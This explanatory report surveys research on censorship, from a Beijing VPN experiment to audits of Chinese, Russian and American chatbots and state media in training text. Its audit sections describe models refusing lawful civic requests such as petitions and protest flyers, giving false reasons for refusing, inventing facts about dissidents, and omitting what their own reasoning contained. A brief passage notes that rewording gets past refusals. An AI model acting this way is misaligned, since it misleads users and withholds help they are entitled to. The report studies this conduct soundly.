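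The newsletters made little difference either, but the paid quizzes had a lasting effect. While the payments continued, students with both access and encouragement spent 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*. For more than a year afterwards, those who had activated the tool still spent 4.4 minutes a week more there than students with access alone. They read more when there was more to find out, and in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies that Chinese media could not report freely, their reading time was 157 percent above its average.

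When the free subscriptions ended, 23 percent of the students who had received both treatments paid to renew at a reduced price of 4.50 dollars a month, while fewer than 1 percent of the control group bought the tool. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University, reports 52 percent, but that figure includes students who only said they would buy some tool. Some students who had received access alone also renewed. They hardly read any foreign news, so they must have valued the tool for other things.

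Chen and Yang think the students had not looked for foreign news earlier because they underestimated how much it would tell them. Fewer than 1 percent were unaware of censorship, so ignorance of it cannot explain why they had not looked. Fear is also an unlikely explanation, since many willingly read sensitive articles once they knew where to find them. Reading foreign news raised the students' opinion of its value and their trust in it, and lowered their trust in Chinese media. Chen and Yang acknowledge that habit may also have kept them reading.

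The reading changed what students believed. In the final survey, those with access and encouragement correctly answered about 0.9 more of seven questions on censored events than the other students, but did no better on news that Chinese media had covered. Their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. Their forecasts for China's economic growth were 0.9 percentage points lower, and they were more likely to say that the political system needed fundamental change. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21 percent among the other students. They were no more likely to report having joined a protest, and their forecasts for the Shanghai stock market were slightly less accurate.

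These differences are averages over everyone who received both treatments, but fewer than half of them became regular readers, so the effect of reading the news was about twice as large. Chen and Yang calculate a median persuasion rate of 44.8 percent across all outcomes, which is closer to the 65 percent for Russia's NTV than to typical results from democracies. However, they had to turn many of the students' answers into yes-or-no outcomes by splitting them at the median.

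Chen and Yang tested at the start whether students were hiding their real opinions. They asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The others saw a statement expressing that trust in a list and reported only how many items they agreed with, which concealed their answer to any single item. The two methods gave almost the same share of students who did not completely trust the government, about 69 percent and 70 percent.

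Students who read foreign news did not spread it far. If a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The roommates did not know what to ask, and the informed students tended to assume that everybody else already knew. Chinese platforms also censored messages on these subjects, so students had to share the news mainly by word of mouth.

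Chen and Yang then simulated what would happen if all the students at the university had free access. The share who could correctly answer a yes-or-no question about the Panama Papers rose only three points, from 65 percent. With encouragement as well, it reached 98 percent. The simulation assumes that the government does not respond, which is unlikely if a whole university starts reading banned news. But it shows why a government can tolerate a firewall that people can get around, as long as few of them want to read what it blocks.

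### When people do look

Friction should therefore fail when people suddenly want something badly enough. In September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which millions of people on the mainland regularly used. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that by 30 September, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs. Users of one online forum were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute.

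Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block of Instagram led more people in China to use Twitter and Facebook, which the government had banned years earlier. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, 53 percent of active Instagram users, an estimated 8 to 16 million people, evaded the firewall to keep their access. On the day of the block, new Twitter accounts from China rose by more than 600 percent. People who had shown no interest in politics began to discuss the protests and interact with activists.

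Even so, the block drove away nearly half of Instagram's active users in China, so it partly worked. The government's mistake was to take away something people already enjoyed. The students in Beijing, by contrast, had never regularly read the *New York Times*, and most of them did not miss it. People can also overcome friction during a crisis, because they will make an effort to find information that affects their safety. Roberts cites survey evidence that many more people used VPNs in the days after the 2015 explosion in Tianjin.

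However, getting past the censors does not always turn people against their government. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance cut off much of the Dresden district. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this difference in *Opium for the Masses* to study viewers' opinions in formerly secret surveys from the winter of 1988–89. The 3,564 respondents, mostly teenagers and young adults, answered anonymously. In Dresden, 64 percent never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the seven other districts.

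Viewers of West German television expressed about the same support for the regime as non-viewers, but they had chosen to watch and may have been more critical to begin with. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared people in Dresden with people elsewhere, and scaled up the difference to account for people whose viewing did not depend on where they lived. They estimate that watching increased support for the regime by 11 to 15 percent. For example, viewers felt more attached to East Germany.

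The most likely reason is that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, which made a dull life easier to bear. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Reports of crime and unemployment may also have made the West less attractive to viewers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Dresden resembled the other districts in its housing, health care, occupations and past voting. But only one district was cut off, so some local peculiarity could still have affected the result. Viewers' greater contentment did not save the regime, which collapsed within a year of the survey.

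### What carries over to chatbots

None of these studies involved a chatbot, so we can only infer how their findings apply to one. A search engine returns a list of sources, and even a censored list may contain a page that hints at the missing story. A chatbot usually gives a single answer, and users who don't know about an event can't tell that the answer leaves it out, like the roommates in Beijing who did not know what to ask. A fluent answer may also satisfy their curiosity, whereas a page that fails to load might have made them look elsewhere. A censored chatbot could therefore reduce the demand for information as well as the supply.

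An uncensored chatbot might have the opposite effect, because people who used it for homework or translation could come across political information they would never have looked for, as Instagram users did after they installed VPNs. The East German study gives reason to doubt that this would always hurt the government, since people might use even a foreign chatbot mostly for work and amusement. Suddenly blocking a popular chatbot would still be risky, but less so if there were a good domestic substitute.

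Users are also less likely to notice a chatbot's omissions collectively. The Instagram block affected millions of people, who could complain about it and teach each other to evade it. When a chatbot leaves something out, only one user sees the answer. Because answers vary between conversations, that user may assume that the omission is due to chance or that the model lacks the information. An open refusal is more likely to arouse suspicion, and users can share screenshots of it. A government that wants to avoid a backlash therefore has reason to prefer omissions and deflections, although Chinese models do refuse some political questions outright.

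Chatbot users, however, have a new way to get around censorship without paying for a VPN or installing anything. They can reword the question, ask about the subject indirectly or switch to another language. This will help only if they suspect that the first answer was incomplete and care enough to try again. The Beijing students knew about censorship and had a free tool that took less than a minute to set up, but few of those given only access used it to read the news.

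Rewording may also become less effective as filters improve. Wordplay defeated keyword filters on Chinese social media because they matched characters without regard to meaning, so the government needed large numbers of human censors. A language model used as a filter could recognise many paraphrases, as a human censor does, at a much lower cost per message. Rewording a question also cannot recover information that the developer removed before pretraining and that the chatbot cannot find on the web.

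## What do models built under state censorship refuse to say?

Chinese law holds firms responsible for what their chatbots produce, much as it already held social media platforms responsible for their users' posts. Researchers can measure part of the effect by asking models from several countries the same political questions and counting the refusals. It is harder to establish why a model refuses, because American models also refuse political requests that are legal in the United States.

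### China's rules for generative AI

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Chinese government issued in July 2023 and put into effect on 15 August. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values". It also bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. Article 4 names no particular events or people and leaves firms to decide which ones it covers.

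Before a firm opens a chatbot to the public, it must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Both requirements apply to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", wording that reflects the older censors' concern with collective action. The firm must also use lawful training data, screen content, and retrain the model to keep illegal material from appearing. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the process in 2024. By November 2025 the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

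The CAC continues to check models after their launch. Pan and Xu, citing the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, write that specialised CAC teams audit models and pay particular attention to how often they respond "appropriately" to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the CAC also ran a campaign against the abuse of AI technology, which covered what models learn from as well as what they may answer. It reported that the firm Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web text, while 360 and DeepInsight had made their systems more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Firms that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

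### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, though somewhat fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot.

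When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five models from outside China, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals. DeepSeek dates from early 2025 and the other three Chinese models from 2023. Their developers have since replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date.

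Pan and Xu found three kinds of completely wrong answers. In the first, the model disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was a democracy activist. In the second, the model left out the central fact. One answered that the government manages the internet according to law, but did not mention the Great Firewall. In the third, the model made something up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect censorship.

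Wrong answers are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals because models also invent things when their training text contains little on a subject. The non-Chinese GPT models were completely wrong 6 to 10 percent of the time. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong about 8 percent of the time, and only DeepSeek, at about 22 percent, was far above the GPT models' range.

Regulation is the obvious explanation for the refusals, but Pan and Xu consider several others. Chinese developers may train their models on more Chinese text, which is already heavily censored. If this were the main cause, the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. Chinese developers may also have less computing power or different customers. If that explained the refusals,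 their models should do badly on all political questions, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions.

The test with less sensitive questions doesn't rule out censored training text as the cause of the refusals. Pan and Xu checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on these 30 topics. Chinese training text probably also covers them better than the sensitive ones, so a model that had merely learned from censored text might show the same pattern. Pan and Xu also count short answers such as "I don't know" as refusals, though these may reflect a real lack of information. The comparison between languages is stronger evidence against this explanation, because English text on dissidents and protests is plentiful.

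The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused much less often than the three later Chinese models. This also hints that regulation increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may also explain the difference. They stress that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

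These figures may understate the censorship in the chatbots' own apps, because Pan and Xu sent their questions through the interface for software developers (the API). When they tried the chatbots by hand, some questions made Ernie Bot close the conversation and erase it. Censorship also affected people who weren't asking about politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription near it praises Mao Zedong.

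### The same request in different countries

A model that refuses many political questions may be cautious about everything. To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests from "an ordinary citizen" on 18 policy topics, such as pension reform and voter identification, and sent them to newer models. Each request came in three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy and in invented towns, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. For example, a request about the minimum wage concerned Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version and Lyon and Marseille in another. All the requests involved lawful, non-violent activities.

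Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 percent of the English requests set in China, 24 percent of those set abroad and 28 percent of those set in invented towns. Kimi explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request was set in two Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Doubao accounted for nearly two-thirds of the refusals of requests set abroad. It refused 61 percent of those requests, while the other three models each refused 11 to 13 percent.

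Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, for instance in a protest, a petition drive or a strike. The other half asked for help with something the user would do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. Asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate from 24 to 54 percent even for pro-government causes, and from 42 to 66 percent for anti-government ones. For community events with no political content, such as a charity book drive, it raised the rate by only about eight percentage points.

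This matches what King, Pan and Roberts found on Chinese social media, where censors removed calls to gather whether they supported or opposed the government. Doubao and Qwen refused requests that involved organising other people much more often than requests that didn't. The gap was smaller for Kimi, but DeepSeek refused both kinds about equally often.

The Chinese models also refused 42 percent of requests for help with criticism that involved no organising, whereas the human censors had left a good deal of harsh criticism online. To test whether the models could distinguish criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues showed them the same requests in Chinese and asked only whether each one involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified 95 percent of the requests that involved no organising, so their extra refusals can't be explained by a failure to recognise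 the distinction. Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organising in China.

Liu and colleagues argue that such broad refusals deprive the government of some of what it learns from tolerated criticism. The loss may be small, because people can still write and post criticism themselves, and a government that can see refused requests still learns about the grievances behind them.

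The researchers then repeated the experiment in Chinese. The effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 percentage points compared with 27 in English. The setting mattered much less. Open refusals were 18 points more common for China than for foreign countries, compared with 62 points in English. Part of the reason is that 23 percent of the Chinese answers steered the user towards official channels or hedged so heavily that they gave at most part of the help requested, compared with 2 percent in English. If these answers count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese widens to 32 points.

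The 86 percent figure therefore applies to English requests, while most people in China presumably write to chatbots in Chinese. The Chinese results are also less certain, because they rest on a preliminary classification by two AI reviewers. But they show that auditors who count only open refusals, or ask only in English, can misjudge what Chinese users experience.

Liu and colleagues did not find firm evidence that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. They compared refusals of 58 harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election or staging a coup, with refusals of 58 non-political requests of similar severity. Chinese models refused 89 percent of the political requests and American models 65 percent. For the non-political requests, the rates were 100 and 94 percent, so the gap between the two groups was 18 points wider for politics. This difference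 was not statistically significant, because about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least this large. It disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models.

This does not contradict the results for requests set in China, because the harmful requests ask for help in seizing or abusing power, and refusing to plan a coup is not censorship. The comparison does show that an overall refusal rate is not very informative when it depends so much on which few models the researchers choose.

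Rewording a request can get past many refusals by both Chinese and American models, so these refusals hinder most users but do not stop determined ones.

### Refusals by American models

The four American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23 percent of the requests set in China, none of those set in foreign democracies and almost none of those set in invented towns. Nearly all the refusals were of requests for help with organising people, and the models refused almost half of such requests set in China. Chinese law does not require the models' developers to make them refuse. The models may do so because organising even a lawful protest in China is dangerous, and developers train their models to avoid putting people at risk.

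The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) finds the same tendency across more countries. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek. It asked each for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board wrote in English from an Australian internet address and repeated each request five times.

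On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models, as these eight show:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
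| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both the model that refused nothing and one that refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive countries, so these differences do not simply follow company policy. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which again suggests that models are more likely to refuse requests connected with protest. When the Board asked for opinions about leaders, the type of country made no significant difference, and the models declined 41 percent of the time for both groups. It also made no significant difference for requests involving violence, which the models refused more than 90 percent of the time.

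The reasons models give for refusing are unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. One reason it gave was that it did not produce material attacking world leaders, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. Other refusals cited local law, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the king, although the user was in Australia.

Local law cannot fully explain the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, where criticising the government is legal, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The model may treat anything connected with the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive. The Board could not determine whether the refusals came from the training text, general caution in post-training or deliberate restrictions.

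Governments that punish criticism may benefit when models they do not control refuse to answer, whatever the cause. The benefit could be greater in Thailand or Turkey than in China, which began to block ChatGPT in February 2023. But it is limited as long as people can choose among several models, because they can ask Grok if Claude or Gemini 3 Pro refuses.

### Russian models

Russian chatbots sometimes refuse to discuss the war in Ukraine even when the official position would be an acceptable answer. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's presidential human rights council, complained that Yandex's Alice and another Russian assistant would not answer questions about the status of occupied Donetsk and Luhansk or the massacre in Bucha. He said ChatGPT at least presented both sides. The Moscow Times' *Russian Chatbots Slammed for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that Yandex's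 head of AI development hinted that the reason was the risk of criminal prosecution for a wrong answer. Yandex evidently considered it safer to refuse than to try to state the official position correctly every time.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared Russian models with others on a larger scale, asking 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3 percent were refusals. The Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat stood out for refusing most often when asked in Russian and about people born in Russia. Some of their refusals to quite different questions were identical, which suggests that a separate filter had replaced the model's answer.

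DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen likewise refused requests about people born in China more often than requests about others. But Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, most often refused requests about people from the United States and other developed countries. A firm may avoid domestic politics to stay out of controversy, so refusals about domestic politicians are not by themselves a sign of state censorship.

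Ynetnews' *Russia and Belarus unveil censored 'patriotic AI' to rival the West* overstates this audit's findings when it cites them as showing that the leading Russian models are the most politically censored of the 14. The audit asked about politicians from all over the world, and models might rank differently on questions like Pan and Xu's, which concentrate on what China censors. Counting refusals also misses some of the censorship. Baidu's model seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out accusations or achievements that at least 80 percent of the answers from all models mentioned. The evidence for these omissions is thin because only nine of the 57 Chinese figures had anything that so many answers mentioned, and Baidu's model gave short answers in general.

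A smaller test of Alice gave the opposite result on language. *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, by Ihor Samokhodskyi of the research group Policy Genome, tested six chatbots with seven questions about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The Kyiv Independent reports that Alice refused 86 percent of the questions in English, or six of the seven. It answered in Russian, and Respublica reports that six of its seven answers supported Kremlin claims, such as that the Bucha massacre was staged.

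With seven questions, a single answer changes the rate by 14 percentage points, and Samokhodskyi did not set out to prove intent. The two audits may also disagree because Noels and colleagues asked a model about individual politicians, while Samokhodskyi asked a consumer assistant, more than a year later, about claims on which the Russian government has a fixed position. A firm no longer needs its model to refuse once it has worked out an answer that the authorities will accept, so a falling refusal rate could mean that censorship has become more thorough.

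### In the model or in the service

Chinese models have restrictions both in their weights and in their providers' services. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found filters in one such service by accident while testing how well 20 models answer questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.6, refused 20 of the questions as "high risk" on its own service. Kimi answered all 20 when the identical requests were sent through another company's service, so the block must have been outside the model's weights.

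Such filters can be crude. Kimi refused eight questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek's own service refused five about the same company. Kimi also refused two questions about the American clothing firm Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions that protests in Hong Kong disrupted business, and six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Refusals were rare overall, but none of the questions was about politics, and no model from outside China refused any of them.

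The Oversight Board's results suggest that the restrictions are in the models' weights. The Board ran the two DeepSeek models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms instead of DeepSeek's own service, with the platforms' content filters switched off, and they still refused about a third of the requests about restrictive countries. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar earlier findings that DeepSeek-R1's political refusals persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on its answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites research that found most of R1's refusals were political and unrelated to safety.

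A model can also withhold information that it has already produced. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares that reasoning with the final answer. When queried through DeepSeek's official API, the model seldom refused outright, but its answers often omitted politically sensitive material that appeared in its reasoning. The differences were greatest for requests that mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilise people.

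Running an open-weight model on one's own computer therefore removes the provider's filter but leaves the restrictions in the weights. Those restrictions can also spread unintentionally to other products, because foreign companies build applications on Chinese models and train smaller models on their answers. Ball and Hackemann point out that retraining can undo refusals, and anyone with the published weights and enough skill can attempt it. But removing refusals does not fill gaps left by the pretraining text, so the altered model may make up answers about events missing from that text.

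## Do models favour the government of the country or language they come from?

Researchers have found that models tend to favour their developer's country, but that even American models tend to describe the Chinese government more favourably when the user writes in Chinese. They test for this slant by giving the same task to models from different countries, or to one model in different languages. A model can be slanted in this way even if it answers every political question.

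### Models from different countries

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, rather than asking the models for their political opinions. Six of the models were American, four Chinese and three Russian, and the rest came from Europe and the Middle East. The prompt was only "Tell me about" and the person's name, much as an ordinary user might ask. In a new conversation, each model then judged from its own description, on a five-point scale, what the writer probably thought of the person.

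The judgments varied with both the developer's region and the language. A comparison of Chinese models writing in Chinese with American models writing in English illustrates the combined effect. The people whom the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much more favourably. This comparison changes the developer and the language together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

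Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Baidu's model was more favourable than Alibaba's Qwen to advocates of central planning and less favourable to advocates of disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba also wants to compete abroad. If so, a model's slant depends on the firm's customers as well as its government.

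Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the developer's country from the language. They took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, such as the treatment of Uyghurs and American policy on Taiwan. They combined these with 100 realistic writing tasks, such as a letter to one's boss or the outline of a report. Two American and two Chinese models each wrote 36,000 texts, half in English and half in Chinese. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text by its stance on the issue. These are the results for the 30 issues that concern China, with the remaining texts neutral or refused:

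| Model | Supportive, English | Supportive, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 31% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3 | 12% | 22% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 38% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen-3 | 13% | 39% | 27% | 11% |

In English, DeepSeek was critical about as often as GPT-4o-mini. In Chinese, all four models became more supportive, and the two Chinese models changed most. The Chinese and American models differed more than average on Uyghurs, Tibet, censorship of entertainment and cyber-espionage, where the Chinese models were favourable or neutral and the American ones were more critical.

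On issues concerning the United States, the developer's country mattered more. The Chinese models were critical in 19 percent of their English texts and 30 percent of their Chinese ones. GPT-4o-mini was critical in about one in ten texts in either language, and Llama in about one in six. Lim and Röttger stress that the comparison between developers is only descriptive, because models from the two countries differ in training text, post-training and much else.

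### Leaders and the war in Ukraine

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked four models to rate six national leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. They ran the survey over three days in March 2025, with totals ranging from 1,200 runs on DeepSeek to 10,000 on the French model Mistral. All four models rated Volodymyr Zelensky, Emmanuel Macron and Joe Biden favourably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping favourably, and it also rated Putin higher than the Western models did.

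Whether DeepSeek favours Xi depends on the comparison. It rated him higher than the other models did, but lower than it rated Macron. It rated him slightly below neutral on human rights. When asked about countries in English, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. It rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

DeepSeek preferred Zelensky to Putin, so it did not simply adopt Russia's view of the war in Ukraine. But Lim and Röttger found that Chinese models were more critical than American ones of the United States' role in the war. That role was among the five American issues on which Qwen's English and Chinese texts differed most. A model can favour Ukraine's president and still criticise the United States, and a test that covers only leaders would miss that criticism.

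A model's answers can also differ from its owner's opinions. Grok rated Zelensky very favourably while Elon Musk was publicly attacking him. Chang and colleagues note that Grok, unlike the other models, learns a good deal from posts on Musk's platform X.

Other audits, using different measures, also find that models favour their home country. Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom around the world with a human benchmark. The models generally gave lower ratings than the benchmark, but five of the six were more generous to their home country than this tendency would predict. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five Chinese models with ten false claims from state-affiliated Chinese media, on subjects such as Taiwan's democracy and the South China Sea. The models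 repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 percent of the time. This figure combines the two outcomes, so it does not show how often the models endorsed the official line.

### Why measurements of slant differ

Chang and colleagues used a forced choice, making the model pick a number. Such answers are easy to compare, but people seldom ask a chatbot to rate a president from 1 to 5. Buyl and colleagues point out that models' answers to direct questions vary with the exact wording, and that models tend to pick options in certain positions. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, adds that political orientation tests have their own biases.

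A forced choice may also trigger a restriction that an ordinary request would not. DeepSeek's reasoning before it rated Xi described the subject as highly sensitive and included a plan to avoid commenting on domestic policies. The final answer then expressed firm support for his leadership. That answer may reveal more about the rules in DeepSeek's post-training than about how the model would describe Xi in an essay on Chinese history.

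Open answers are closer to ordinary use, but they have to be graded. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, each model graded its own descriptions. A model that treats praise of Xi as normal might grade a flattering text as neutral, which would hide some of the model's slant. Lim and Röttger instead had people label 500 texts, tested six models against those labels, and used the model that agreed with them best as the grader. The annotators agreed with each other well but not perfectly, so some of the grader's apparent mistakes are probably matters of opinion.

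The measured slant also depends on how answers are compared. Waight and colleagues compared answers in pairs and found DeepSeek-R1's more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99 percent of their questions. Lim and Röttger classified texts individually and rated 38 percent of DeepSeek-V3's Chinese texts on China as supportive, compared with 31 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. The models and questions differed, but the two methods could give such different figures even for the same texts. If one model's answers are always slightly more favourable to China than another's, they will be rated more favourable in every pair, yet most texts from both models may still be classified as neutral. Pairwise comparison therefore shows how consistent a slant is, while classifying individual texts gives a better idea of its size.

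Researchers also have to decide how to treat refusals. In a pairwise comparison, a refusal typically loses to a substantive answer, so a model can seem critical of a leader it merely refuses to discuss. Leaving refusals out avoids this error, but then the comparison covers only the questions the model answered.

### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues studied whether a government can cause slant in models it does not regulate. They focused on state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects, regardless of which outlet prints it. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that other research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

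They then looked for overlapping passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64 percent) shared long sequences of words with the state-coordinated articles. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, at 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword, while for football and the weather it was close to the average.

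Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. People and other sites evidently copied the rest, so a developer who blocked official websites would still collect most of this text. The true share of state-influenced writing is probably higher than 1.64 percent, because the two sets of articles cover only some of what the Chinese government scripts or selects.

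*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' Good Authority article for general readers, reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a collection than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure includes copies of state-produced news from anywhere on the web, but only the Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia's text, the ratio fell to 12.

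OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether these companies' models had memorised official phrases. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so they had probably seen the official text in training. The test does not show how much they saw, or whether it affected their answers to questions.

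To measure that effect, the researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics from the same years, and a third on ordinary web text without the state-coordinated articles. They then gave all versions the same English post-training and asked them 144 questions about China.

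After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The original model called China autocratic, as did a version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied this and described China as a democracy that reflected "people's democracy".

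This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text, so it establishes cause and effect for Llama 2. But it may exaggerate what happens in commercial models. Text used late in training probably has more influence than earlier text, and the scripted articles came last. Llama 2 had also been trained on hardly any other Chinese text that could balance them. Ordinary web text also made the model more favourable, though less so. Some slant can therefore come from Chinese writing that officials did not script, although censorship affects that writing too.

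### The same question in Chinese and English

The additional pretraining on scripted news most affected answers in Chinese. Among other languages, the effect was largest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese. The researchers therefore predicted that commercial models would give more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. The assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, no better than chance.

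The same pattern appeared in other models when language models graded the answers. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China in 69 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear difference for Britain and the United States, so answers in Chinese are not simply more favourable to governments in general.

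The researchers also used 822 real requests mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 real questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. The models were again more favourable in Chinese. However, in a sample of the ChatGPT conversations, only about 30 percent of the political requests sought information or opinions. Half asked for text for schoolwork or a job, and most of the rest asked for help with proofreading, translation or summaries.

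These comparisons changed only the language of the question, so they show that language affects the answer, but not why. State-coordinated text in the training data is one possible explanation. Censorship may also have removed critical Chinese text before developers could collect it, and people who write in Chinese may sincerely hold more favourable views of China. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) proposes instead that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

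These explanations are compatible. Pretraining could give a model both an official and a critical way of describing the Communist Party, and post-training could then influence which one it uses in which language. For instance, if developers do most of their post-training in English, that training might correct the English answers more than the Chinese ones. A decisive test would be extremely expensive, because it would require training the same large model twice, once with the state-coordinated text and once without it, and then applying the same post-training to both.

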